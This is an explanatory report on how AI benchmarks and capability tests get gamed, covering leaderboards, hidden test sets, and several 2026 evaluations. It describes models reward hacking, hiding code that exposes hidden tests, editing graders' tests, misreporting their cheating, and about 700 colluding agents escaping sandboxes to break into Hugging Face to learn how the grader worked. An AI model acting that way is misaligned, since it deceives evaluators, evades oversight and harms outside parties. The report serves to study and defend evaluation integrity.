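In June, Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks using signs such as whether people download the resulting files, not just votes. These measures have needed fixes too. One score tracked how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, which gave models that made more mistakes more chances to succeed. In September, Arena changed it to count getting things right the first time.

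Arena also has a commercial interest in its relations with developers. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it sells evaluations to AI laboratories and businesses, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that these sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June. Strict limits on private testing would restrict companies that Arena wants as customers, though nothing in the dispute over such testing suggests that a developer bought a better rating.

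### Matching the repairs to the problems

Fresh votes are the best remedy for lucky selection because they work however many variants the developer tried, but their effect depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. Suppose the top scorer among 27 equally good variants is rated 30 points too high after 540 votes, then gets 2,000 new ones. The expected excess is zero if Arena uses only the new votes, but about 6 points if it pools them with the old ones (30 × 540/2,540). The rules don't specify which it does. Arena can drop old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards using only that month's votes.

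Singh and colleagues recommended limiting private entries, for example to three at a time. In the table, that would reduce the excess from 30 points to 13, so it corrects for luck less well than fresh votes do. A limit does more to reduce unequal access to data. When the team entered three private variants instead of one, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. But a limit would make it harder for a developer to find a variant that people really prefer.

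Their other main proposal was to publish the rating of every entry, with no option to withdraw it. The winner's rating would still be too high, but readers who saw the ratings of the other 26 variants could allow for that. They could also see how much the variants differed, which would largely settle the argument about the simulation. To prevent the confusion over Llama 4, Chatbot Arena would also have needed a rule that the released model be the same as the ranked one.

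None of these measures corrects for voters' preference for long answers, since new voters probably share it. Style control adjusts for length and the other style features it includes. It can't help when voters prefer a wrong answer because they don't know it is wrong, and collecting more of their votes would make the rating more precise without removing the error. Detecting that error requires questions with answers that have already been checked.

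## Hidden and changing test questions

Questions with checked answers can show whether a model is right, but only until whoever is preparing for the test gets those answers. Evaluators can hide the questions or keep replacing them, and schools did a little of both when they added unexpected audit questions to an exam. How well these methods make scores reflect skill again depends on what has leaked.

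### Re-making an old test

Image recognition researchers had this worry long before chatbots. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs used to test whether a program can name what each photograph shows. For almost ten years, researchers had tuned their programs against the same test images, so the best scores might have reflected quirks of those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes new test sets built by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. For ImageNet, the researchers used the same photo website, a similar range of upload dates and the same instructions for the people who checked the labels.

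Every program did worse on the new images. Scores fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the ranking hardly changed, and on ImageNet a simple formula predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A program that scored 70% on the old images would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score about 68.6%, so a 10-point lead on the old test became a lead of about 11 points on the new one. If later programs had owed their progress to tuning on the old images, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, the programs scored almost exactly what they had on the original test.

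*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained much of the extra difficulty. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the two sets on how often people agreed that a picture showed the labelled object. That measure is noisy, and some pictures score well on it by luck, so the new images were less clear than they seemed. The regressional mechanism had affected the check itself. Engstrom and colleagues measured the agreement again and corrected for the noise, which left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. As with the audit questions in New York's exams, a lower score on a new test may only mean that the test is harder.

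Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, avoids the matching problem by dividing one set of data into two parts. Entrants see their scores on the public part on a leaderboard throughout the contest, but their scores on the private part decide the winners. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), a study of more than a hundred Kaggle contests led by Rebecca Roelofs, found little sign that entrants had tuned their programs to the public part. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores mostly move in parallel, although both vary considerably and the gap between them is wide in some contests.

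Contamination is a problem for language models that image models mostly didn't have. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new school word problems written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Scores dropped unevenly from GSM8K to GSM1k. The worst-affected models lost up to 13 percentage points in the paper's first version and up to 8 in a revised one, while the leading models of the time lost little. Some families of models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. Uneven drops matter more than the even ones on ImageNet because a model with an inflated score can rank above a better one.

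### Looking for inflation across many benchmarks

Writing a thousand new questions is expensive. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for signs of gaming in scores that already existed. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and the slope depends on the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this to 1,324 scores put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year.

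If developers optimise for particular benchmarks, models should look more capable on those than on others. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever reported a score on it. They compared nine such benchmarks with ten that none of the eight had reported, all created since 2024. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, because random splits of the benchmarks produced one at least as large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on which benchmark was used to fix the scale.

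This is some evidence against widespread, severe inflation, but with only 19 benchmarks, a moderate effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Reporting a score is also a poor sign that a developer optimised for the benchmark. A developer may report a benchmark it did nothing special for, or train on similar tasks without reporting the result. Both cases make the two groups look more alike.

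The fitting procedure cannot detect inflation that affects every model equally. If every developer trained for a benchmark and every model gained the same amount, the formula would treat the benchmark as easier and leave the models' estimated capabilities unchanged. Averaging over models can also conceal a single developer's gaming. For example, the Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and Google's Gemini models did better on a benchmark about recognising places. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence of specialisation, which could be real skill. They left out systems built specially for one benchmark, and the comparison excluded older benchmarks, which had had the most time to leak. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the work, and two of its staff were among the paper's co-authors.

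### How repeated scoring leaks a hidden test

A contest entrant can learn something about the answers to hidden questions without seeing the questions. In a contest with 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions, for example, an entrant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 100 sheets of random answers and learn only whether each sheet scored above half. They could then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, which would leave 100 sheets that are each right about 51.3% of the time, and answer each question by a majority vote of the sheets.

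The combined sheet will score about 60%, or about 69% if the entrant uses 400 random sheets. The entrant has still learned nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions. Honest entrants can produce a milder version of the same effect by trying many changes to a program and keeping those that raise the public score. The Kaggle results suggest that this usually does little harm in practice, but most of those entrants weren't trying to exploit the leaderboard.

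Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed giving entrants less feedback by showing a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the entrant's first random sheet scored 50%. Another random sheet will reach 55% less than once in a thousand attempts, so the displayed score will almost always stay the same. The entrant could have predicted this, so they learn almost nothing from it. But an honest entrant whose program has improved by 2 points also sees no change.

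The protection depends on having enough hidden questions. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number needed to keep the leaderboard's error below ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts an entrant controls. Halving the error takes eight times as many questions, and so does an entrant having eight accounts instead of one. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can fail badly when the hidden set is small, as it often is in fields where data are expensive.

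### Programs tuned to the measured conditions

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied what happens when an AI model does the repeated submitting. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips, on 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. The search repeated four steps:

1. The model received the task description, the best program so far and detailed results from the last attempt.
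2. It wrote a revised program.
3. The test software checked the program's answers and timed it under several conditions, such as particular input sizes.
4. The revision replaced the best program only if it scored higher.

After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final program under one condition that the search had not used. Of 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster under the measured conditions, 16 (30%) did not keep that gain under the new one.

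Nine of the 16 programs had been tuned to the measured conditions in ways that made them worse under others. In one task, a setting called `d` was always 2 during the search. Claude wrote a fast route for that value, and the program's score rose to 8.14 times the original's. With `d` set to 3, it still gave correct answers but ran at 0.90 times the original speed. Two other programs gave wrong answers under the new condition, and three used a strategy that suited only the measured data or sizes. The last two were not flawed, because the chip was already running at its limit and no program could have gone much faster. Without those two, the rate is 26%.

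The 30% figure also leaves out some gaming. Three of the task descriptions accidentally disclosed the held-out condition, and four winning programs contained a special code path for it. These programs passed the final test, so they counted as successes. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, all four special code paths disappeared. In one task, the final program had been 2.31 times faster than the original under the held-out condition, and its replacement ran at 0.68 times the original's speed.

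Nobody had told the models to game the test, and selection by score was enough to produce these programs. The models may still have known they were tailoring programs to the test, since GPT-5.5's explanation of one program mentioned that the benchmark's sizes were already known. The rates are rough because Gallego used one type of chip and ran each combination of task and model once.

### How much feedback can inflate a score

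Gallego also gives a limit on inflation, based on how much information the search receives. With probability at least 1 − β, the measured score exceeds the true average score by no more than

r = B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

Here B is the range of possible scores, k is the number of bits of feedback, and N is the number of test cases, drawn at random from all the cases that matter. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new program beat the old one. When k is large, the limit scales with √(k/N), so quadrupling the feedback doubles the limit and quadrupling the number of test cases halves it. The limit holds for any strategy, whether or not it is meant to game the test.

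For the entrant with 100 random sheets and 1,000 questions, the limit on score inflation at 95% confidence is about 19 percentage points. The majority vote gained 10 points. Gallego proves that a similar trick can always reach inflation of this order if programs can tell which test case they are running on, so a better analysis could not make the limit much smaller. The limit is still a worst case, and an ordinary search may inflate scores far less.

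The limit is useless for the chip programs. Even if the model had received only one bit in each of 10 rounds, three test conditions would give r = 1.33B, which is more than the whole range of scores. Guaranteeing the score to within a tenth of the range would take about 530 conditions, or about 67,000 with the detailed timings that the models actually received. A test of this kind needs a separate condition that the search never uses.

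The held-out condition also has to be hard to guess, because keeping it secret offers little protection when there are only a few plausible options. Models often wrote special code for input sizes that were powers of two, so a held-out size of 512 might have missed the problem, while 192 and 1,536 exposed it. One model prepared for a standard cryptographic setting that nobody had disclosed, presumably because it knew the standard.

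### BaitBench's planted shortcuts

A hidden test can show that a score is inflated without anyone reading the program that produced it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in three prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that works on the public test data but not on a hidden set.

In the first task, the same entities, which could be customers or machines, appear in both the training data and the public test. Each entity's result is

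result = part predictable from its features + fixed offset for that entity + noise

The offset can't be predicted from the features, but an agent can look up the entity's results in the training data and predict their average. This works only for entities in the training data, and the hidden set contains only new ones. In the second task, the public test contains near-copies of training examples. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so any score reliably above 50% must come from fitting the public answers.

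Seven agents attempted the tasks, and two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, classified each run. They classified 57.1% of the results as reward hacking, and the rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. By task, the rate was 82.5% on the one with repeated entities, 72.5% on the one with near-copies, and only 16.3% on the coin flips.

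Half the runs included an explicit warning against leaked data, duplicates and overlapping entities, which lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The second figure is more informative because, without the warning, an agent asked to get the best public score had some reason to think that looking up an entity's past results was allowed. A company predicting the behaviour of existing customers would want it to use those results.

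The hidden scores agree with the judges' verdicts but can't independently confirm them, because the judges had seen the scores before deciding. On the two tasks with a real pattern to learn, the typical error rose by 1.005 on the hidden set in runs judged to be hacking, compared with 0.012 in the others. A third judge, from a model family that wasn't among the agents, gave a similar overall hacking rate of 59.5%.

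Hidden tests may add less when the cheating is easy to see. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking in programming tasks. An AI judge alone caught the unambiguous cases very well, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. In BaitBench, by contrast, the program that looks up an average is ordinary code, and it is a shortcut because it fails on new entities.

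### Rewarding skills the evaluator cannot test

Hidden questions can also affect what developers choose to work on. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game. The tasks that matter to society differ in importance, and the evaluator can test only some of them. The developer chooses how to train its model to get the highest score, while the evaluator wants the best average performance across all the tasks, weighted by importance.

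If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the multitask problem returns because a developer gains nothing by working on unlisted tasks, even if nobody has seen the questions in advance. Truong and colleagues prove that no published fixed list can guarantee the best result for society if it omits some tasks.

Now suppose the evaluator keeps the list secret and scores the model on one task picked from it at random. The developer has to prepare for each task in proportion to how likely it seems to be on the list. Take a subject with ten equally important topics, of which the evaluator can test five. A developer who has seen the list works on those five, while one who has no idea which topics are on it spreads its effort over all ten.

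This works only because the developer doesn't know that the evaluator can never ask about the other five topics. The secret list gives the developer no reason to work on a topic it has never thought of, or one it is sure the evaluator hasn't thought of.

The mistake is also hard to sustain. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each round, the developer gradually learns which topics come up. Truong and colleagues limit the resulting harm, called misalignment, after t rounds:

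misalignment ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

Misalignment is how far the developer's model falls short of the best possible average performance over the tasks in F. B is now the most that the choice of model can change performance on any one task, and |F| is the number of tasks. The result assumes that the developer knows of every task in F and starts with beliefs that match the tasks' real importance.

With 1,000 tasks and 10 revealed in each round, the limit is 0.04B after one round, 0.36B after 10, 0.67B after 20 and 0.99B after 33. It passes B after 34 rounds, and since misalignment can't exceed B by definition, the formula provides no useful limit from then on. With a weekly test, the guarantee would run out in about eight months. The theory would then no longer rule out that the developer's model is as bad as possible, though it wouldn't imply that it is.

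Replacing the questions won't help if the new ones cover the same five topics. The evaluator has to find the gaps in the test, for example from users' complaints or a review of the languages and subjects covered, and add tasks to fill them. In a simulation based on the results of 48 AI models on a multiple-choice test, misalignment kept rising without such corrections. With them, it rose at first and then fell, and faster corrections kept it lower. Real evaluators may struggle to keep up. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large collection of benchmarks for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years while researchers published hundreds a year.

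In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) also treat benchmarking as a game between a test designer and competing developers, but they take nearly the opposite approach to narrow preparation. Under their tune-before-test rule, the evaluator gives every model the same training on the task before scoring it, so a developer gains little by training for it in advance. In their model of the game, this ranks the AI models by underlying quality. However, the evaluator must be able to train every model, which outsiders usually can't do with the leading commercial ones.

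### Noise and lost scrutiny

Revealing fewer tasks keeps the test unpredictable to developers for longer, but it makes each score less reliable. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of σ, an average over k randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of about σ/√k. The table uses σ = 20 percentage points and |F| = 1,000.

| Tasks revealed per round | Standard error of the score | Rounds until the misalignment limit passes B |
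|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 334 |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 34 |
| 40 | 3.2 points | 9 |
| 100 | 2 points | 4 |

A test with only one task would keep the evaluator's hidden tasks secret for years, but it would be nearly useless for choosing between two good models. Giving every model the same tasks in each round helps, because an unusually easy set then raises all the scores together.

Noise can also weaken the incentive to improve. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI benchmarks. A developer that dislikes risk treats an unpredictable score as a cost, since expensive training may not show up in the result. For a single question, they find that the best weight in the total score is

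weight = w × x / (x + r × s)

where w is how much society values improvement on that question, x is how easily developers can achieve it, s is the noise, and r is the developer's dislike of risk. If r × s is as large as x, the question should get half the weight it would have without noise, which also halves the reward for improving on it.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. OpenAI's engineers found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tests. If a hidden benchmark has a similar share of faulty tests, only its owner can find them, and the owner may not want to publicise them. The organisers of a session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argued for benchmarks that are never published, so that models can't be trained on them. But if a model runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the questions there. The evaluator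 can withhold the answers, but after the first test the questions stay secret only if the developer doesn't keep them.

### Who holds the questions: FrontierMath

People have to trust whoever holds a hidden test not to favour anyone. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. Our World in Data notes that only 12 are public. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and cited the model's FrontierMath result as evidence of a breakthrough.

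OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Epoch AI kept this quiet until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. OpenAI therefore had access to most of the test, which was hidden from its competitors and the public.

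None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and it has denied using them to guide o3's development. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI pointed out that AI companies themselves benefit from uncontaminated tests. That is a fair point about internal tests, but it is weaker for scores a company advertises. The promise also covered only training. A company that holds the solutions could still compare several versions of a model on the problems and announce the best result, as developers did with private entries on Chatbot Arena.

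Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which was still in development. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes his statement. Even a completely secret set of 50 questions can reveal only large inflation. If a model can solve a quarter of such problems, its score on 50 of them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Its score on the other 250 would have to be at least about 13 points higher to be clear evidence of inflation.

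## AI agents that cheat during capability tests

Keeping test questions secret offers less protection against an agent, because it can look for the answers during the test. In June 2026, METR got three very different estimates of the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the model's cheating, and trusted none of them.

### The 50% time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model should complete half the time. The length is how long a human expert would need, not how long the model takes. As Transformer's *Against the METR graph* explains, METR measures the model's success rate on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form,

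chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^s)

where s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is 4 hours and s is 1, the model should solve 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A strong model solves most of the short tasks, so its horizon depends heavily on a few long ones. METR (2026) reports that only 31 of the 228 tasks behind the Sol estimates would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated how long the rest would take. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 would take 16 hours or more. METR had already removed 15 tasks from an earlier version and redefined 40 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to game.

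In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed one task's hidden tests, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. By this definition, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR cautioned that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect the rate.

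### Three ways to count a cheating attempt

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Working honestly, the model would have failed every time |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done as well as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | It would have succeeded every time |

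For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if the evaluator counts cheating as success. Those rates imply horizons of about 7, 16 and 37 hours in the formula above with s = 1.

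METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for a customer who wants to know how often the model will do a job within the rules. But a model may cheat on a task it could have solved properly, so counting cheating as failure can understate what the model is able to do. When the evaluator is trying to find out whether a model could cause serious harm, understating its ability is more dangerous than overstating it.

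Counting cheating as success is a poor way to measure the target skill. Extracting an answer from hidden source code takes a different skill from writing the program. The resulting estimate is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

Discarding the cheating attempts is neutral only if the model cheats at random. If Sol mostly cheated when it was stuck, discarding those attempts removes tasks it would otherwise have failed and makes the model look better. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

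METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but it relies on the developer's own figures and an assumption that the trend continued, in place of an independent measurement.

### Why METR found open cheating partly reassuring

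METR noted that Sol cheated openly and that OpenAI had detected and reported similar behaviour inside the company. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It also warned that much less misbehaviour in future models could be more concerning, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

This makes a falling cheating rate hard to interpret. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of one model's cheating and 30% of the next model's. If the first model cheats in 10% of its attempts and the second in 20%, the detected rate falls from 9% to 6% while the true rate doubles. Evaluators therefore need a separate estimate, for each new model, of how much cheating the monitor misses. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Sol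 mentioned being in a test far less often than its predecessor did. That result is also ambiguous, because Sol may have noticed the tests less often or noticed them without mentioning it.

A confidentiality agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of this requirement, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

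### How often models try to cheat

A month later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published cheating rates for five models in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In these tests of hacking ability, a model must find a "flag", a secret string of characters, inside a simulated computer system. The model may hack only within a defined scope and set of rules, and AISI counts any action that goes outside the scope or breaks a rule as cheating. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

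The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures from AISI's charts:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 represents 67 of 475 runs. Each model had 475 runs, so chance alone could move each rate by about 3 percentage points either way. That is too little to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, but it could easily explain the order of the three GPT models. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and attributed much of the difference between models to how developers trained them.

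AISI found the attempts with a monitor, a language model that reads the record of each run and labels the run and its individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss attempts. If it caught 80% of them and raised no false alarms, Sol's measured rate of 12.6% would mean a true rate of about 16%. Because people had identified all the test cases, the test could not measure how often the monitor misses cheating that people would also miss.

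These rates include attempts to cheat that failed. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, no published score came from undetected cheating. This depends on what its reviewers noticed, and AISI acknowledges that the claim has limits.

One run triggered a security alert. AISI had accidentally set up a task that nobody could solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

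### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

AISI tried a much easier check, which was to ask models whether they had cheated. The models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model reported the action accurately but maintained that the rules allowed it, and some of these cases may be honest misunderstandings. A self-report can therefore be truthful about the facts and still fail as a check, because the model is also judging whether it broke the rules.

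The reasoning that many models write out as they work, known as a chain of thought, was somewhat better evidence of cheating but still unreliable. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases. That model determines how much to write before each step, so missing reasoning doesn't imply concealment. Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

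In other cases, AISI saw models consider in their reasoning whether an action would count as cheating, and then take it. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would catch these cases but miss those where the model cheats without mentioning it, so the monitor also needs a record of the model's actions.

### Attempts that a well-built test defeats

In 2025, CAISI searched transcripts from its past evaluations for cheating that had worked. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI report the share of runs in which a model succeeded by cheating. Like AISI's rates, these shares are lower bounds.

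| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code just for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashing the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

An AI tool searched the transcripts, and people confirmed every successful case. The rates are much lower than AISI's, but the two reviews covered different models and tasks, and AISI also counted failed attempts.

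CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so on most of their attempts, but no guess was ever right. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the tests used to grade their work. The edits had no effect because the grader restores the original tests before running them. Hard-to-guess flags and restored tests both work without anyone having to notice the cheating or decide whether it was malicious.

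The average cheating rate can also be low even when a few tasks are badly compromised. Several models exploited the same loopholes in some CVE-Bench tasks. If three of the 15 tasks accounted for all the cheating, and every task had the same number of runs, nearly a quarter of the runs on those three would be false successes. Fixing or dropping three tasks would be much easier than changing the behaviour of every model.

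Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to use AI tools to help review transcripts, to close loopholes and to state the rules clearly in the instructions. They also want each benchmark to have standard rules about what agents may use. In its own tests on SWE-bench Verified, CAISI gave models internet access so that they could install the software they needed, but OpenAI's o3 also used it to read how other people had fixed the bug. Without standard rules, another laboratory could have run the benchmark offline, which would have made it a different test.

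### A grader that checks the method

Some hacking benchmarks check how an agent obtained the flag as well as whether the flag is correct. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks based on real security flaws. In each task, the agent is given a known software flaw and must turn it into a working attack that retrieves a flag. An AI judge then reads the transcript and the agent's files to determine whether the attack used that flaw. An attempt succeeds only if it passes both checks.

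The second check lowered the scores substantially. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but the judge accepted only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 captured 210, and the judge accepted 120. Counting only accepted solutions widened Mythos's lead from 16 to 37.

Some of the rejected attempts were not cheating in the ordinary sense. Agents often noticed a more useful flaw near the one they had been given and attacked that instead, which Wang and colleagues regard as an important sign of ability. Capturing a flag is by itself decent evidence that an agent can break into a system, provided the flag is secret. The judge's verdict is evidence of a narrower skill, whether the agent can exploit a particular flaw, which a defender needs to know when deciding how urgently to repair it.

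To test the judging, two members of the team labelled a sample of transcripts by hand. Excluding one unclear case, a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. Even perfect agreement on 58 cases is consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%. For most models, both judges scored each attempt and people resolved any disagreements between the judges, but the results for Mythos Preview relied on the Claude judge alone. The sample also provides little evidence of how a judge would handle an agent trying to mislead it.

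### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym on several of its models, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Some of the agents broke out of their isolated test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

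At OpenAI's request, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, found a way to leave one another messages through a shared service. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

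Most of this activity came from agents with tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that those it allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part.

Many of the tasks are probably impossible to solve as intended, though a task isn't impossible just because it has never been solved. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the programs, or about 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. Yet OpenAI's models had at some point produced correct answers to all but 198 tasks. If both figures are right, models must have obtained at least 70 to 160 of those answers without using the intended flaw. Getting the flag that way doesn't show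 that a model has the skill the task was meant to measure.

### The grader the agents expected

According to Greenblatt (2026), most of the agents had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, before the attack on Hugging Face began. They had worked out from public material how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.

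The agents kept going because some of them had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the second check. They therefore expected a judge to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. Over the following days, they spent much of their effort trying to make a false solution look genuine. They searched for ways to alter the target programs, the grading process and the records of their own actions, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the grader worked.

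OpenAI's internal version of the grader checked only the flag, not the transcripts. The agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had already worked out, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The two reports differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI describes searching for solutions online as a primary motive, while Wijk and colleagues stress searching for information about the grader. They had AI agents classify 100 transcripts from the hour when most participants joined. In around 60% of the transcripts, the agent was mainly trying to understand or access the grader, and in roughly 30% it was mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped.

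OpenAI's simpler grader missed the original cheat. If the agents had known how that grader worked, they would probably have submitted the flags and finished, and there might have been no attack. But OpenAI would then have had inflated scores and less reason to look into them. The published grader would have been better at catching false solutions if the transcript was accurate, but it also gave the agents a reason to tamper with the transcript. A secret flag that the agents could not calculate would have blocked the original cheat without relying on a judge.

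### Rules and isolation

As far as the investigators could tell, the instructions did not cause the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. A few withdrew for that reason, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, but more than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

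Later experiments suggest that instructions can still have a large effect. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software from the versions it gives customers, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The experiments were preliminary and changed the instructions and the software together. Testing under those conditions is safer but may no longer reveal a model's full ability.

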